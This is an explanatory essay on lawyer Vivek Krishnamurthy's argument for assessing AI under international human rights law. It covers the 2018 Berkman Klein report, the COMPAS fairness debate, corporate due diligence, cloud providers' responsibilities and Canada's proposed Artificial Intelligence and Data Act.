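# Vivek Krishnamurthy on AI and human rights law

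## Krishnamurthy's route to AI and his case for human rights law

Vivek Krishnamurthy is a technology and human rights lawyer who teaches at the University of Colorado Law School and directs its technology law clinic. Since 2018 he has argued that companies and governments should judge artificial intelligence (AI) against international human rights law, meaning the rights set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in the treaties that elaborate it. Those treaties bind the states that ratify them. His views have influence outside universities because he has taken part in lawmaking, as a witness before Canada's Parliament and as an appointee to advisory bodies in Canada and Colorado.

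Krishnamurthy came to AI from corporate practice. He earned a law degree at Yale in 2008, clerked for a year at the Supreme Court of Canada, and then joined the law firm Foley Hoag, where from 2010 to 2014 he divided his time between international litigation and advising businesses on human rights. He then spent five years at Harvard Law School, mostly in its Cyberlaw Clinic, where students work for real clients under a lawyer's supervision. His work turned to AI gradually. The projects in his curriculum vitae include analyses of police phone-tracking devices in 2015 and 2016, and advice in 2017 to a start-up that was designing predictive software for law enforcement. He was the third of five authors on the report *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), and puts his share of the work at 30 percent.

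In 2018 and 2019 he was back at Foley Hoag as counsel while lecturing at Harvard. He also developed a new framework for assessing members of the Global Network Initiative, whose member companies commit to protecting their users' privacy and free expression. The Initiative had by then opened its membership to device makers and telecom network operators, according to an earlier version of his curriculum vitae. The job required him to turn broad rights into tests of what a company does, and in his writing on AI he assumes this is possible. He directed the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) at the University of Ottawa from 2019 to 2023, then moved to Colorado. According to his University of Colorado Law School profile, he now works on using long-standing principles of international law to govern digital infrastructure.

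### The law behind the argument

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 as a resolution, which does not bind states. Raso and colleagues point out that Canada and many others have nonetheless long maintained that states must observe the Declaration because they have joined the UN Charter, which is binding. Two treaties of 1966 made the Declaration's rights binding. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as fair trials, privacy and free expression, and a state's duties under it apply as soon as the state ratifies it. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and living standards, and a state that ratifies it must realise those rights progressively, taking into account its economic condition and resources. States must respect rights in their own conduct and prevent companies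 under their jurisdiction from abusing them. They must still prevent such abuses when they hand a public service to a private contractor.

Companies are not parties to any of these texts. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill part of the gap, though they are not legally binding. They have three pillars: the state's duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, the company's responsibility to respect rights, and victims' access to remedy, which can mean compensation, a corrected decision or other redress through a court or complaints process. To respect rights, a company has to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and reducing the harm that its activities and business relationships cause.

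How much a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. Suppose an employer builds its own screening software, and the software rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. The employer causes that harm. If the employer instead bought the software from a vendor that knew of the defect, the vendor contributes to the harm. A third company that supplied the vendor with a general-purpose language model, and did nothing to encourage the discrimination, may still be directly linked to the harm through the business relationship. The employer should stop the practice and provide remedy. The vendor should end its own contribution, press the employer to change, and take part in the remedy. The model supplier should use whatever influence it has over the vendor, but the Guiding Principles do not require it to provide remedy itself. These categories matter a good deal because an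 AI decision often involves several companies, and the difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is a matter of degree.

### Why ethics principles are not enough

In 2018 the people who worried about AI's social effects mostly wrote about ethics. Raso and colleagues cite *Ethically Aligned Design*, an influential treatise from the engineers' association IEEE, and discussion papers on national AI strategy from France and India. Each is more than 100 pages long and barely mentions human rights. Companies also focused on ethics. Microsoft had promised to follow principles such as fairness, inclusiveness and transparency, and proposed a committee of its own senior officials to oversee them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the research institute Data & Society, Van Veen and Cath (2018) questioned this arrangement, asking when conduct counts as unfair, who decides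 that a violation has occurred, and what happens then. They thought an internal committee was a weak substitute for the courts and public bodies that have spent decades working out what violates a human right and what a victim is owed.

Krishnamurthy and his co-authors argue in their introduction that human rights supply an agreed set of norms for assessing AI and "a shared language and global infrastructure" through which different parties can deal with one another. They mean human rights law rather than moral or philosophical conceptions of rights, and they rely on the commitments states have made, as official UN commentaries interpret them and as courts have applied them to particular cases. A firm that wants to know whether its hiring tool discriminates can therefore start from existing decisions, whereas an ethics code would leave the firm to define fairness for itself. The shared language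 lets an engineer, a regulator and a campaigner in three different countries argue from the same text. The infrastructure includes courts, UN bodies and national human rights institutions that already hear complaints.

The authors credit this point to a June 2018 essay by Jason Pielemeier on the advantages and limitations of applying human rights to AI. They discuss the advantages in their introduction but the limitations only near the end of the report, chiefly as limits of due diligence.

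Krishnamurthy's case for human rights law leaves room for ethics. The report's first finding is that the discussion of AI ethics should expand to include human rights. In October 2018, Krishnamurthy, Hannah Hilligoss and Filippo Raso followed it with a post whose title begins *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"* and adds that AI must also respect rights. They wrote that human rights deserve "pride of place among the navigational aids" that guide the development and deployment of AI. The natural reading is that rights set a minimum, so developers may use ethical reasoning to exceed what human rights law requires but not to fall short of it. The think tank CSIS took a similar position when it introduced a podcast with Krishnamurthy and David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression. CSIS's *A Human Rights-based Approach to A.I.* describes ethics as a critical framework but not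 a replacement for human rights.

Krishnamurthy returned to the subject in two book chapters that he wrote alone, both published in 2021. "AI and Human Rights Law" appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, a survey edited by Martin-Bariteau and Scassa in which every chapter ends by assessing risks, opportunities and gaps in the law. "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: A Contested Relationship" appeared in a collection for practising lawyers, and its title is more guarded than the phrase "pride of place".

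Latonero (2018) made a similar argument that same October, proposing human rights as a "North Star" for AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. But in January 2023, Kate Jones of Chatham House still found that people working on AI governance had, with some exceptions, overlooked human rights as a baseline.

### Treaties bind states, and companies build AI

The treaties create duties for governments, but private firms develop and sell most AI systems. Raso and colleagues agree that businesses are at the forefront of AI, and for that reason they consider the Guiding Principles the most important text here. The Principles are not law themselves, but they clarify how existing human rights standards apply to business.

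Harvard Law School's news article on the report, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, went further. It describes due diligence as "mandated" by the Guiding Principles, and Raso told the school that they define private obligations "regardless of national law". Both claims overstate the Principles' force, since no court can penalise a company merely for ignoring them. Krishnamurthy was milder in the article. He called the human rights framework "a very useful way for thinking about social consequences of business activities" and said he would be gratified if companies used it. He evidently thinks corporate compliance needs explaining, since his 2026 curriculum vitae lists a working paper entitled "Why Do Corporations Respect International Human Rights Law?"

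Reputation may be part of the explanation. Van Veen and Cath observe that being seen as a violator of human rights can seriously harm a company, and that activists can use this to pressure companies where domestic law offers no remedy. But the pressure will be strongest on well-known firms whose customers care about human rights.

The better reply is that a government that has ratified the covenants must protect people from abuse by companies, and can do so by passing laws that bind them. In this way a non-binding standard can become enforceable. Rachovitsa (2025), in *AI and Human Rights*, takes this approach, examining states' obligations across the life of an AI system in light of the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The weakness of this reply is that it depends on governments being willing to legislate. The United States, home to many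 of the largest AI companies, ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992 with a declaration that its main provisions do not take effect in American courts without further legislation, and it has never ratified the economic and social one. Raso and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on governments. In their view, complaints processes outside the state will redress only some of the harm that AI does, and governments have to create effective remedies for the rest.

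The Guiding Principles are little more enforceable than a company's own ethics code. Their advantage is that the company did not write them and cannot quietly revise them.

### Broad wording and conflicting rights

The philosopher Cansu Canca's *Human Rights and AI Ethics* (2019) criticises the 2018 report more sharply and by name. Canca grants that nearly everyone accepts the Universal Declaration, but replies that nearly everyone accepts ethics too at that level of generality. Hard questions arise when accepted values conflict. In the report's own example, diagnostic AI can serve the right to life by catching disease, but it needs patients' data and so intrudes on privacy. No theory is needed if engineers can find a way to have both, but if they cannot, the Declaration provides no rule for choosing. A utilitarian at least has a principle for the trade-off (minimise overall harm), a Kantian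 can ask what consent requires, and a theorist of justice can look at how the burden falls on different groups. Canca adds that the report describes such conflicts without resolving them.

She is right about the report, and about the Declaration read alone. But Krishnamurthy and his co-authors rely on a larger body of law, including the covenants and court decisions, which has a method for handling conflicts. When a state restricts a right such as privacy, judges commonly ask whether the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A hospital regulator could ask the same about a diagnostic system's use of data, including whether less data, or data without names, would be enough. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Su (2022) likewise regards human rights law as an authoritative source of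 definitions for contested terms such as fairness and equality.

Applying proportionality still requires a judgment about how much privacy a faster diagnosis is worth, and that judgment draws on Canca's ethical reasoning. The law adds a procedure, precedents, and someone with authority to decide. Krishnamurthy has not treated the problem as solved, and his earlier curriculum vitae lists a project with Brandie Nonnecke called "The Coming Conflict Between Privacy and Equality".

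Political theorists have a related objection to the word "agreed". An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, criticizes writers who look to human rights for moral certainty, drawing on the view that rights are inherently contested and serve as tools for contesting power. This objection weakens the claim of universal agreement more than the practical argument, because parties to a lawsuit can use the same court even when they disagree about what a right requires.

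More recent critics doubt that a list of rights from the last century is a good tool for finding new kinds of harm. *Do human rights frameworks identify AI's problems?* (2025), an article in the *International Journal of Human Rights*, concludes that frameworks which are too formal, closed and rigid may make it harder to describe current and emerging AI issues, and recommends more pragmatic methods. An assessor who works down a list of rights will tend to find the problems that the list already names. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors have a partial answer, which is that the law grows, though slowly, through new treaties, interpretations and judgments. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) responds to the gaps by proposing that states write a bill of rights specifically for AI. He wants them to start with a non-binding text because no comprehensive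 and widely supported plan exists yet. His proposal is a milder challenge to Krishnamurthy's position because it keeps the human rights framework and questions only whether the existing texts are enough.

### Human rights and inequality

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, has made the best-known case that human rights demand too little. He argues in *Not Enough* that human rights became the highest ideals of the age while wider economic justice was neglected. Rights to food, housing or education guarantee the poor a minimum but do not limit the wealth of the rich. A review in Commonweal quotes his claim that even "perfectly realized human rights" are compatible with "radical inequality". *Inequality and Human Rights*, Katharine Young's review in *Inference*, summarises his charge as being that the language of human rights has done little to prevent the gap between rich and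 poor. He does not hold the human rights movement responsible for that gap. The book's critics include the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, who finds its main strengths in the descriptive chapters.

If AI automation made a few companies enormously rich while every worker it displaced received retraining and a decent income, human rights law would offer little basis for objection, however wide the gap in wealth became.

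Krishnamurthy and his co-authors have two responses to this. They deliberately look beyond privacy and free speech to economic, social and cultural rights, which brings work and living standards into the assessment. They also write that government must deal with AI's distributive consequences "by means of the democratic process". Krishnamurthy told Harvard Law School that these "profound distributive effects" had surprised him, but he was referring to how AI can strengthen a right for some people and weaken the same right for others, not to the distribution of wealth. In the report's answer to Moyn's question, human rights law can show that an AI system has pushed someone below the minimum, while taxation, labour law and competition policy have to deal with how far above it anyone else may rise.

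## The 2018 Berkman Klein report on AI and human rights

In *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, Krishnamurthy and his co-authors apply human rights law to six uses of AI. His co-authors were Filippo Raso, Hannah Hilligoss, Levin Kim and Christopher Bavitz, the most senior of the five, who managed Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. The Government of Canada sponsored the project. According to Harvard Law School, part of the money came from the Digital Inclusion Lab at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. The authors say the views are theirs alone, though they describe a draft strategy paper from the same ministry as one of two significant documents in the field.

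The report covers systems that make decisions once reserved for people, whether they follow fixed rules or learn from data. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any task as well as a human. It also excludes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which other researchers had studied more closely. Raso and colleagues worked from published material and drew "reasonable inferences" about likely effects, partly because companies treat the details of their systems as trade secrets. Their conclusions therefore predict effects across a whole sector, and a particular product may do better or worse.

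### Measuring the difference AI makes

Under the report's method, an assessor first establishes how well an institution respected human rights before it used AI, including whether people could get its mistakes corrected, and then identifies what AI changes. If rights are better protected than before, AI has had a positive impact, even if the institution still violates rights. For example, the assessor compares an AI credit score with the conventional score it replaces, which had its own faults. Without the first step, people blame or praise AI for conditions that existed before it. Krishnamurthy told Harvard Law School that many of the coming problems would arise because technology was "automating bad human processes".

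This is a sensible way to decide whether to adopt a system, but it fits less well with the law of individual rights. Suppose a court wrongly jails thirty people a month and a new tool reduces that to twenty-five. Under this method, that is an improvement, but each of the twenty-five still has a complaint. If they include five people whom a judge would have released, the monthly total doesn't show it.

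Raso and colleagues trace AI's effects to three sources. The first is training data, because a system that learns from biased decisions will tend to repeat them. The second is design. The lender ZestFinance, for example, sorted the time an applicant spent reading its terms and conditions into categories such as 0, 1 or 2, and someone had to choose the cut-off points. An assessor can examine the data and design before a system goes into use. The third source is the system's interaction with its surroundings, whose effects can be hard to detect even after the system is in use. If people learn that lenders study their social media, some will stop saying what they think, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

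### Criminal risk scores

Courts use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail, how long a sentence should be, and who gets parole. In the 1920s, statisticians began looking for factors that predict reoffending. Raso and colleagues find several faults in later tools, which relied on questionnaires that officials filled in. Two officials could score the same person differently when a question called for judgment, such as whether someone was antisocial. The data had gaps because the people courts considered most dangerous were in prison and could not reoffend. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods also distorted the records. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada noted that a tool developed on a majority population may not be valid for minorities.

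A later paper that Mullainathan co-wrote reports that judges without a tool also misjudge risk, releasing many high-risk defendants before trial while jailing low-risk ones. Newer tools can draw data directly from government databases, and some use machine learning to adjust the weight of each factor as results come in. If these tools predict risk better than judges do, courts could use them to release more low-risk people.

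The best-known evidence against such tools is ProPublica's 2016 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS, a commercial product, scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and then searched public records for new offences over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants.

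Raso and colleagues repeat the 45% and 23% figures but describe them inaccurately. They refer to "convicts" whom COMPAS classified as "high risk", but ProPublica studied people awaiting trial and counted medium scores together with high ones. Even when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given one.

The company that makes COMPAS, equivant, disputed the conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, objecting that the error rates ignored the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. By ProPublica's count, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Among those with higher-risk scores, 63% and 59% did, so a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. A later recheck, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how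 ProPublica had built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the four percentages above are also unreliable. It had little effect on the share of non-reoffenders with higher-risk scores, which was ProPublica's main complaint.

Both sides could be right about the same scores, for a mathematical reason. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examine three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

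- **Calibration:** of the people in each group who receive a score of 60%, about 60% reoffend.
- **Balance among those who do not reoffend:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance among those who do reoffend:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts every outcome perfectly.

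In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B will reoffend. A calibrated tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 20%. In group A, 75 people get the higher score, and 45 of them reoffend. In group B, 25 people get it, and 15 of them reoffend. The score means the same thing in both groups. Yet the tool gives the higher score to 30 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (60%), compared with 10 of the 70 in group B (14%).

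To prove this in general, let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of those who do not, and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on a computer producing the scores, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limit.

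Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more. Raso and colleagues cite the theorem but do not say which measure the right to equality requires. This is a gap in a report that presents human rights as an agreed set of norms, because a court hearing a challenge to COMPAS would need an answer.

Some of the evidence for risk scores comes from the same researchers. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used machine learning to work out which defendants should get bail. According to Raso and colleagues' summary of the results, New York City could detain 40% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime, or detain the same number and have 25% less crime. The gains would extend to violent crime, and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would also fall. But this was a proof of concept, and the researchers had to estimate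 what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A real court might not achieve the same results, since judges can ignore a score.

The report leaves the effect on equality undecided because these two bodies of evidence point in opposite directions. Biased records may cause a tool to repeat old discrimination, but the New York results suggest that a tool could reduce it. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors expect low-risk defendants to gain liberty if the tools predict better than people, an assumption they acknowledge other researchers had questioned. They expect the right to a fair hearing to suffer, because a defendant can hardly challenge a score when its maker keeps the formula secret or nobody can explain the result. This last conclusion is the best supported of the three because it holds whether or not the scores are accurate. In December 2018, Krishnamurthy, Bavitz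 and three others published *Assessing the Assessments*, on how American states had bought and introduced these tools.

### The other five uses

Raso and colleagues assessed each use of AI against the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their 2018 verdicts on the remaining five uses were as follows.

| Use of AI | Rights likely to gain | Rights likely to suffer | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
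| Credit scoring | Work, education, living standards | Privacy, expression, association | Equality |
| Medical diagnosis | Life, work, education, living standards | Privacy | None |
| Content moderation | Personal security, moderators' working conditions | Expression, privacy | Equality |
| Hiring | None | Privacy, expression, association | Equality, fair pay |
| Essay scoring | Education, living standards | Privacy | Expression |

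The report's assessment of credit scoring shows how one system can help and harm the same right. Conventional scores work badly for people with little borrowing history, who are often young, recent immigrants or members of minorities. AI lenders can judge them on other evidence, and one lender, Lenddo, claimed to have approved 15% more applicants while cutting defaults by 12%. But that evidence may include data about people the applicant is associated with. In 2009, before AI lending was common, American Express cut a Black businessman's credit limit because other customers of the shops he used had poor repayment records. The positive half of the assessment depends heavily on lenders' own figures, which the report acknowledges with the caveat "if these early results are accurate".

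Hiring has the least favourable row in the table, even though human recruiters already discriminated. In American experiments cited in the report, applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with identical résumés but African-American-sounding names. Software could hide the names, but it could also learn the same prejudice from past performance reviews, and it is better than a human recruiter at finding out which organisations an applicant belongs to.

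Newer evidence supports the report's conclusion about diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights: Opportunities & Risks* reported that an image-recognition system had correctly identified cancerous skin lesions 72% of the time, compared with 66% for dermatologists, but that doctors were still better at general diagnosis.

Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. These results support the Berkman Klein report's optimism about health, at least for this use. The report's warning about privacy still applies, since these systems need large collections of medical records.

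The report's summary is more pessimistic than its case studies and could easily mislead someone who reads nothing else. In the summary, the authors write that AI's effect on equality, expression, association, assembly and work had so far been "more negative than positive". But in the case studies, they leave the effect on equality undecided wherever they chart it, and they expect the right to work, or conditions at work, to improve in three of the six uses of AI.

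The report had been downloaded 20,213 times from the research repository SSRN by July 2026. Some later writers have presented it as even more negative. Gentelet and Mizrahi, in a chapter on human-centred AI governance, cite it for the statement that advances in AI have "wrought a surge in human rights violations", but Raso and colleagues did not count violations, so their work cannot show a surge. The philosopher Cansu Canca more fairly criticises them for describing conflicts between rights without resolving them, as they do in their discussion of COMPAS.

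### Due diligence and its limits

Raso and colleagues mainly recommend human rights due diligence, the continuing search for harm that companies should carry out under the UN Guiding Principles. They point out that industrialisation began to change Britain in the eighteenth century, but Parliament started to deal with its consequences only in the middle of the nineteenth. Similarly, cars were common decades before the United States passed a comprehensive safety law in 1966. AI is the first technology of this importance to mature since the Guiding Principles appeared, so they think society can develop the controls alongside it. At a minimum, they want public policy to ensure that everyone who builds AI systems carries out due diligence. They also suggest that governments could require or encourage companies to show their training data and results to outside reviewers.

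The eleven large companies then in the Global Network Initiative had already promised due diligence on privacy and free expression, and independent assessors checked them every two years. Small firms were less likely to know they had any such responsibility, although a small AI firm can acquire millions of users quickly. Krishnamurthy had already co-written a guide to users' rights for early-stage companies in 2016. Even a well-informed developer may know little about how its product affects people if customers supply their own data and decide how to use the product.

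A second difficulty is predicting a system's effects. Developers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular result, and they are even less able to predict how people will adapt to it. For this reason the Guiding Principles treat due diligence as continuous, so a company has to keep checking a system after release. The report says this may require measurements that nobody has yet invented.

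The third difficulty is providing a remedy, which is where due diligence helps least. Existing complaints systems work best when a few people have suffered serious and obvious harm. Mining companies, for instance, have set up schemes to compensate victims of sexual violence. But AI can slightly harm a great many people, most of whom never notice.

Raso and colleagues illustrate this with a borrower who applies to ten lenders. Seven refuse and three offer a loan. If some of the seven discriminated, the borrower may never suspect it, because lenders refuse people for many reasons and three said yes. A borrower who did suspect it would have to find out what the law requires as proof, then pay an expert to analyse an algorithm that the lender protects as a trade secret. The possible award is small, since the borrower did get a loan, perhaps on slightly worse terms. Giving up would be the sensible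 choice for this borrower and every other applicant in the same position.

The discrimination would show up in a comparison of thousands of applications, but only the lenders hold those records. A public regulator with the power to demand them could find the pattern without waiting for a complaint, so the authors' suggestion about outside reviewers deserves more than the brief mention it gets in the report. Courts may do better in criminal cases, where defendants' rights are more precisely defined. Even there, the authors mention criticism of the US Supreme Court for declining to hear *Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant's challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing.

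Economic and social rights raise a further problem. A company may discover through due diligence that its product will put thousands of people out of work. The state has a duty to protect the right to work, but human rights law gives the company hardly any guidance on whether it should retrain those people, delay the product, or do nothing.

The authors leave such questions of distribution to governments because a company has no authority to decide who should be made worse off so that someone else can benefit. In their view, only democratic institutions can legitimately decide that, and countries may reasonably make different choices. They also cite Richard Locke's research on factory labour, which found that private programmes to improve conditions depend heavily on the strength of public regulation.

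The argument is convincing for jobs and taxes but weaker for risk scores, where the government itself uses the tool and the people scored wrongly may belong to a minority with few votes. Human rights law exists partly to protect such people from majorities. The authors say that governments must respect rights when they make these choices and should set up ways to hold their own algorithms to account. But a legislature that wanted to comply would still have to decide for itself which of the competing measures of fairness the right to equality requires in the case of COMPAS.

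## Canada: cloud computing, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and online harms

The 2018 report dealt with companies that build or use AI systems. At the University of Ottawa, Krishnamurthy also studied the companies that rent out the computing power these systems need, and his article *With Great (Computing) Power Comes Great (Human Rights) Responsibility* appeared in the *Business and Human Rights Journal* in 2022. Cloud customers use processors, storage and software in someone else's data centre and pay for what they use. Almost anyone with an account and a means of payment can do this, so a firm with a few employees can affect millions of people.

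Krishnamurthy concentrates on infrastructure services, which supply raw processing power and storage, and platform services, which supply ready-made tools, such as transcription or face recognition, that customers can combine into their own products. LEO Technologies, a Californian firm, used Amazon's transcription tool in Verus, a system for monitoring prisoners' phone calls. Prison staff search the transcripts for keywords. Some searches, such as those aimed at gangs, may be legitimate, but an Alabama prison being sued over its conditions used Verus to look for evidence that would help its defence. By January 2022 LEO claimed to have transcribed more than 107 million conversations.

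### What a cloud company owes

Krishnamurthy doesn't say definitively whether Amazon contributed to the harm or is only linked to it, as the UN Guiding Principles use those terms, because experts disagree about how to distinguish the two. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, looked at how far a company enabled or encouraged the harm, what it knew or should have known, and what it did to reduce the risk. Krishnamurthy adds that the more specific a service is, the more likely its provider is to be contributing. A company that sells face recognition has more reason to expect its product to be used for surveillance than one that rents out general-purpose processors.

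That is a useful starting point, but it could understate the responsibility of infrastructure companies. Clearview AI, a small New York company, copied more than 10 billion images from social media to train a face recognition system for police. Krishnamurthy infers that it must have rented infrastructure, since few organisations could afford to own that much computing capacity, though he found little evidence of who supplied it. A provider that knew what Clearview was doing would have borne considerable responsibility, even if its service was a general-purpose one.

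He asks platform providers to assess the risks of each tool, alone and combined with others, and to consider offering the riskiest ones only to vetted customers in countries that respect rights. Infrastructure providers should examine a country's record before building there. His example is Google's decision to build a data centre in Saudi Arabia, which CIPPIC had campaigned about while he was its director. Providers should also look for high-risk customers, much as banks must check who their clients are, and might use billing data to spot suspicious patterns. Their contracts could require customers to respect human rights or to provide remedy when they cause harm. Amazon has some power to insist on such terms, since LEO would have to reprogram much of Verus to move to a competitor.

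Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* (2022) warns that nobody has a clear way to assess the role of cloud services in abuses, and that providers would probably put up serious resistance to government restrictions. Monitoring customers also puts their privacy at risk, especially if a provider looks beyond billing records to the data they process. Krishnamurthy's article is weakest on what the injured person can obtain. He lists responsibility for remedy among the questions that still need work, so a prisoner whose calls were misused would learn from the article what Amazon ought to investigate, but not whether Amazon owes him anything.

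### What AIDA would have done

Cloud companies can ignore this advice unless a legislature turns it into law. Canada's government proposed binding rules for AI on 16 June 2022, when it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two parts proposed a Consumer Privacy Protection Act and a tribunal to hear appeals under it.

AIDA defined AI broadly, as any system that used machine learning or another technique to process data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, in order to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. It applied to people and companies that designed, developed, made available or managed the operation of such a system in the course of international or interprovincial trade, but not to government institutions.

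Most of the bill's duties applied only to "high-impact" systems. Those responsible for one would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, and meet transparency and notification requirements. The bill allowed financial penalties for violations and created new criminal offences. It left the government to define "high-impact" later by regulation, so in 2022 a company selling software that ranks job applicants could not tell whether most of the law would apply to it.

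The minister of innovation, science and industry would enforce the act, including by monitoring companies and ordering outside audits. The minister could delegate some or all of this work to a new AI and Data Commissioner, who would come from a department under the minister and whose job would be to "assist" the minister.

### CIPPIC's objections

In June 2023 CIPPIC published *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023), which compared AIDA with the European Union's proposed AI Act and concluded that the Canadian bill risked being out of date from its first day. Krishnamurthy's curriculum vitae gives him half the credit, but CIPPIC says Melissa Liauw, then a student intern, was the main author and that he assisted. His testimony to Parliament four months later is therefore better evidence of his own views.

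The report's first demand was that AIDA apply to the federal government. Federal police and border officers can harm a person at least as much as a company can, and the main constraint on their use of AI was a 2019 Treasury Board directive that a later government could easily withdraw. The directive had not stopped the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) from secretly using Clearview. This example is weaker support for legislation than it seems, because the Privacy Act had not stopped the RCMP either; the Privacy Commissioner found that they had violated it. To work better than the Privacy Act, AIDA would have needed a check before police began using a system and an enforcer willing to confront another part of the government.

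Liauw and Krishnamurthy also wanted Parliament to define "high-impact system" in the act itself. In a companion document in March 2023, the government had defended leaving the definition to regulations. It argued that regulations would allow a more precise definition, keep the law compatible with foreign rules, and be easier to update as the technology changed. It also wanted to avoid unduly burdening the AI industry. Liauw and Krishnamurthy replied in the CIPPIC report that a definition in the act would itself help make the law compatible with Europe's, and that a small business should not have to consult three documents to find out whether the law applied to it.

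CIPPIC was right that Parliament should not pass a law without knowing what it covers. Its suggestion, systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians", would not have helped the small business much, since a firm could argue for months about whether its product's impact was substantial. The European proposal listed specific uses, which gives more certainty but needs regular revision. Liauw and Krishnamurthy acknowledge the complaint that the European approach was too prescriptive for general-purpose models, and that AIDA's broader wording might adapt more easily. A list in the act, with a power to add to it by regulation, would have met most of the concerns on both sides.

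The objection to the enforcer is the strongest of the three. The minister's department was also responsible for attracting investment and promoting innovation, so the commissioner might have had to penalise a company that colleagues were trying to bring to Canada. CIPPIC preferred an independent regulator, citing guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that regulators should be at arm's length from government and free of conflicting goals. It said this would follow Europe, but the proposed European AI Board was advisory, and national authorities would do most of the enforcing. Canada's own Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to Parliament, is a better model. Other digital rights advocates also told The Logic that the bill was too narrow and its enforcer not independent enough.

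Some lawyers on the business side disliked the same features. Barry Sookman of the law firm McCarthy Tétrault told the committee that the bill gave a minister so much power that it was "an affront to Parliament", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told* (2023). He also complained that it left high-risk systems undefined. CIPPIC wanted Canada to move closer to Europe, but Sookman (2024) recommended waiting and following trading partners such as the United States and Britain. ITIF, a technology policy institute, made an economic case for caution in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), noting that Canada was strong in AI research but its businesses were slow to adopt the technology. Neither argument answers the complaint about independence, because a country that regulates lightly still needs someone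 impartial to apply its rules.

### The hearing of October 2023

Krishnamurthy testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 26 October 2023, after his move to Colorado. His opening remarks were about children's privacy. He wanted companies to put children's best interests ahead of their own commercial interests, and to use the strongest privacy settings by default on products that children were likely to use. AIDA came up when members asked him questions (*Evidence*, 2023).

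Krishnamurthy treated the privacy act and AIDA as two halves of one system, in which the privacy act controlled what data went into AI and AIDA controlled what people did with the result. Clearview showed why Canada needed both. It had collected photographs without consent, and once it had trained its model, Canada needed separate rules for how anyone could use the model. When a member who had read his cloud article asked about human rights, he used the prison phone calls to explain how companies with few legal or compliance staff could now use other people's data in similar ways.

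The committee's chair asked about a clause that let organisations disclose personal information for research without consent, provided they told the Privacy Commissioner first. Krishnamurthy replied that notice was not enough. He said the research might consist of training an AI model, which can retain personal data and later reproduce it for a user. He wanted organisations to assess such risks before disclosing anything. He added that the Cambridge Analytica scandal had begun with a disclosure of data for research.

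He said AIDA should forbid some uses outright and match its other requirements to the level of risk. He also wanted it to cover every AI system to begin with, including those whose developers had shown the risk to be low. He called the proposed European law weak but said it at least covered every system. That was generous to the proposal. Liauw and Krishnamurthy's report describes its demands on low-risk systems as some transparency duties and encouragement to adopt voluntary codes.

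Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member and the government's main defender at the hearing, said AIDA had been through more than 300 consultations. Brenda McPhail of McMaster University had told the committee there was virtually no public consultation before the bill appeared. Both statements could be true, since Turnbull did not say when the consultations took place or whether they were public.

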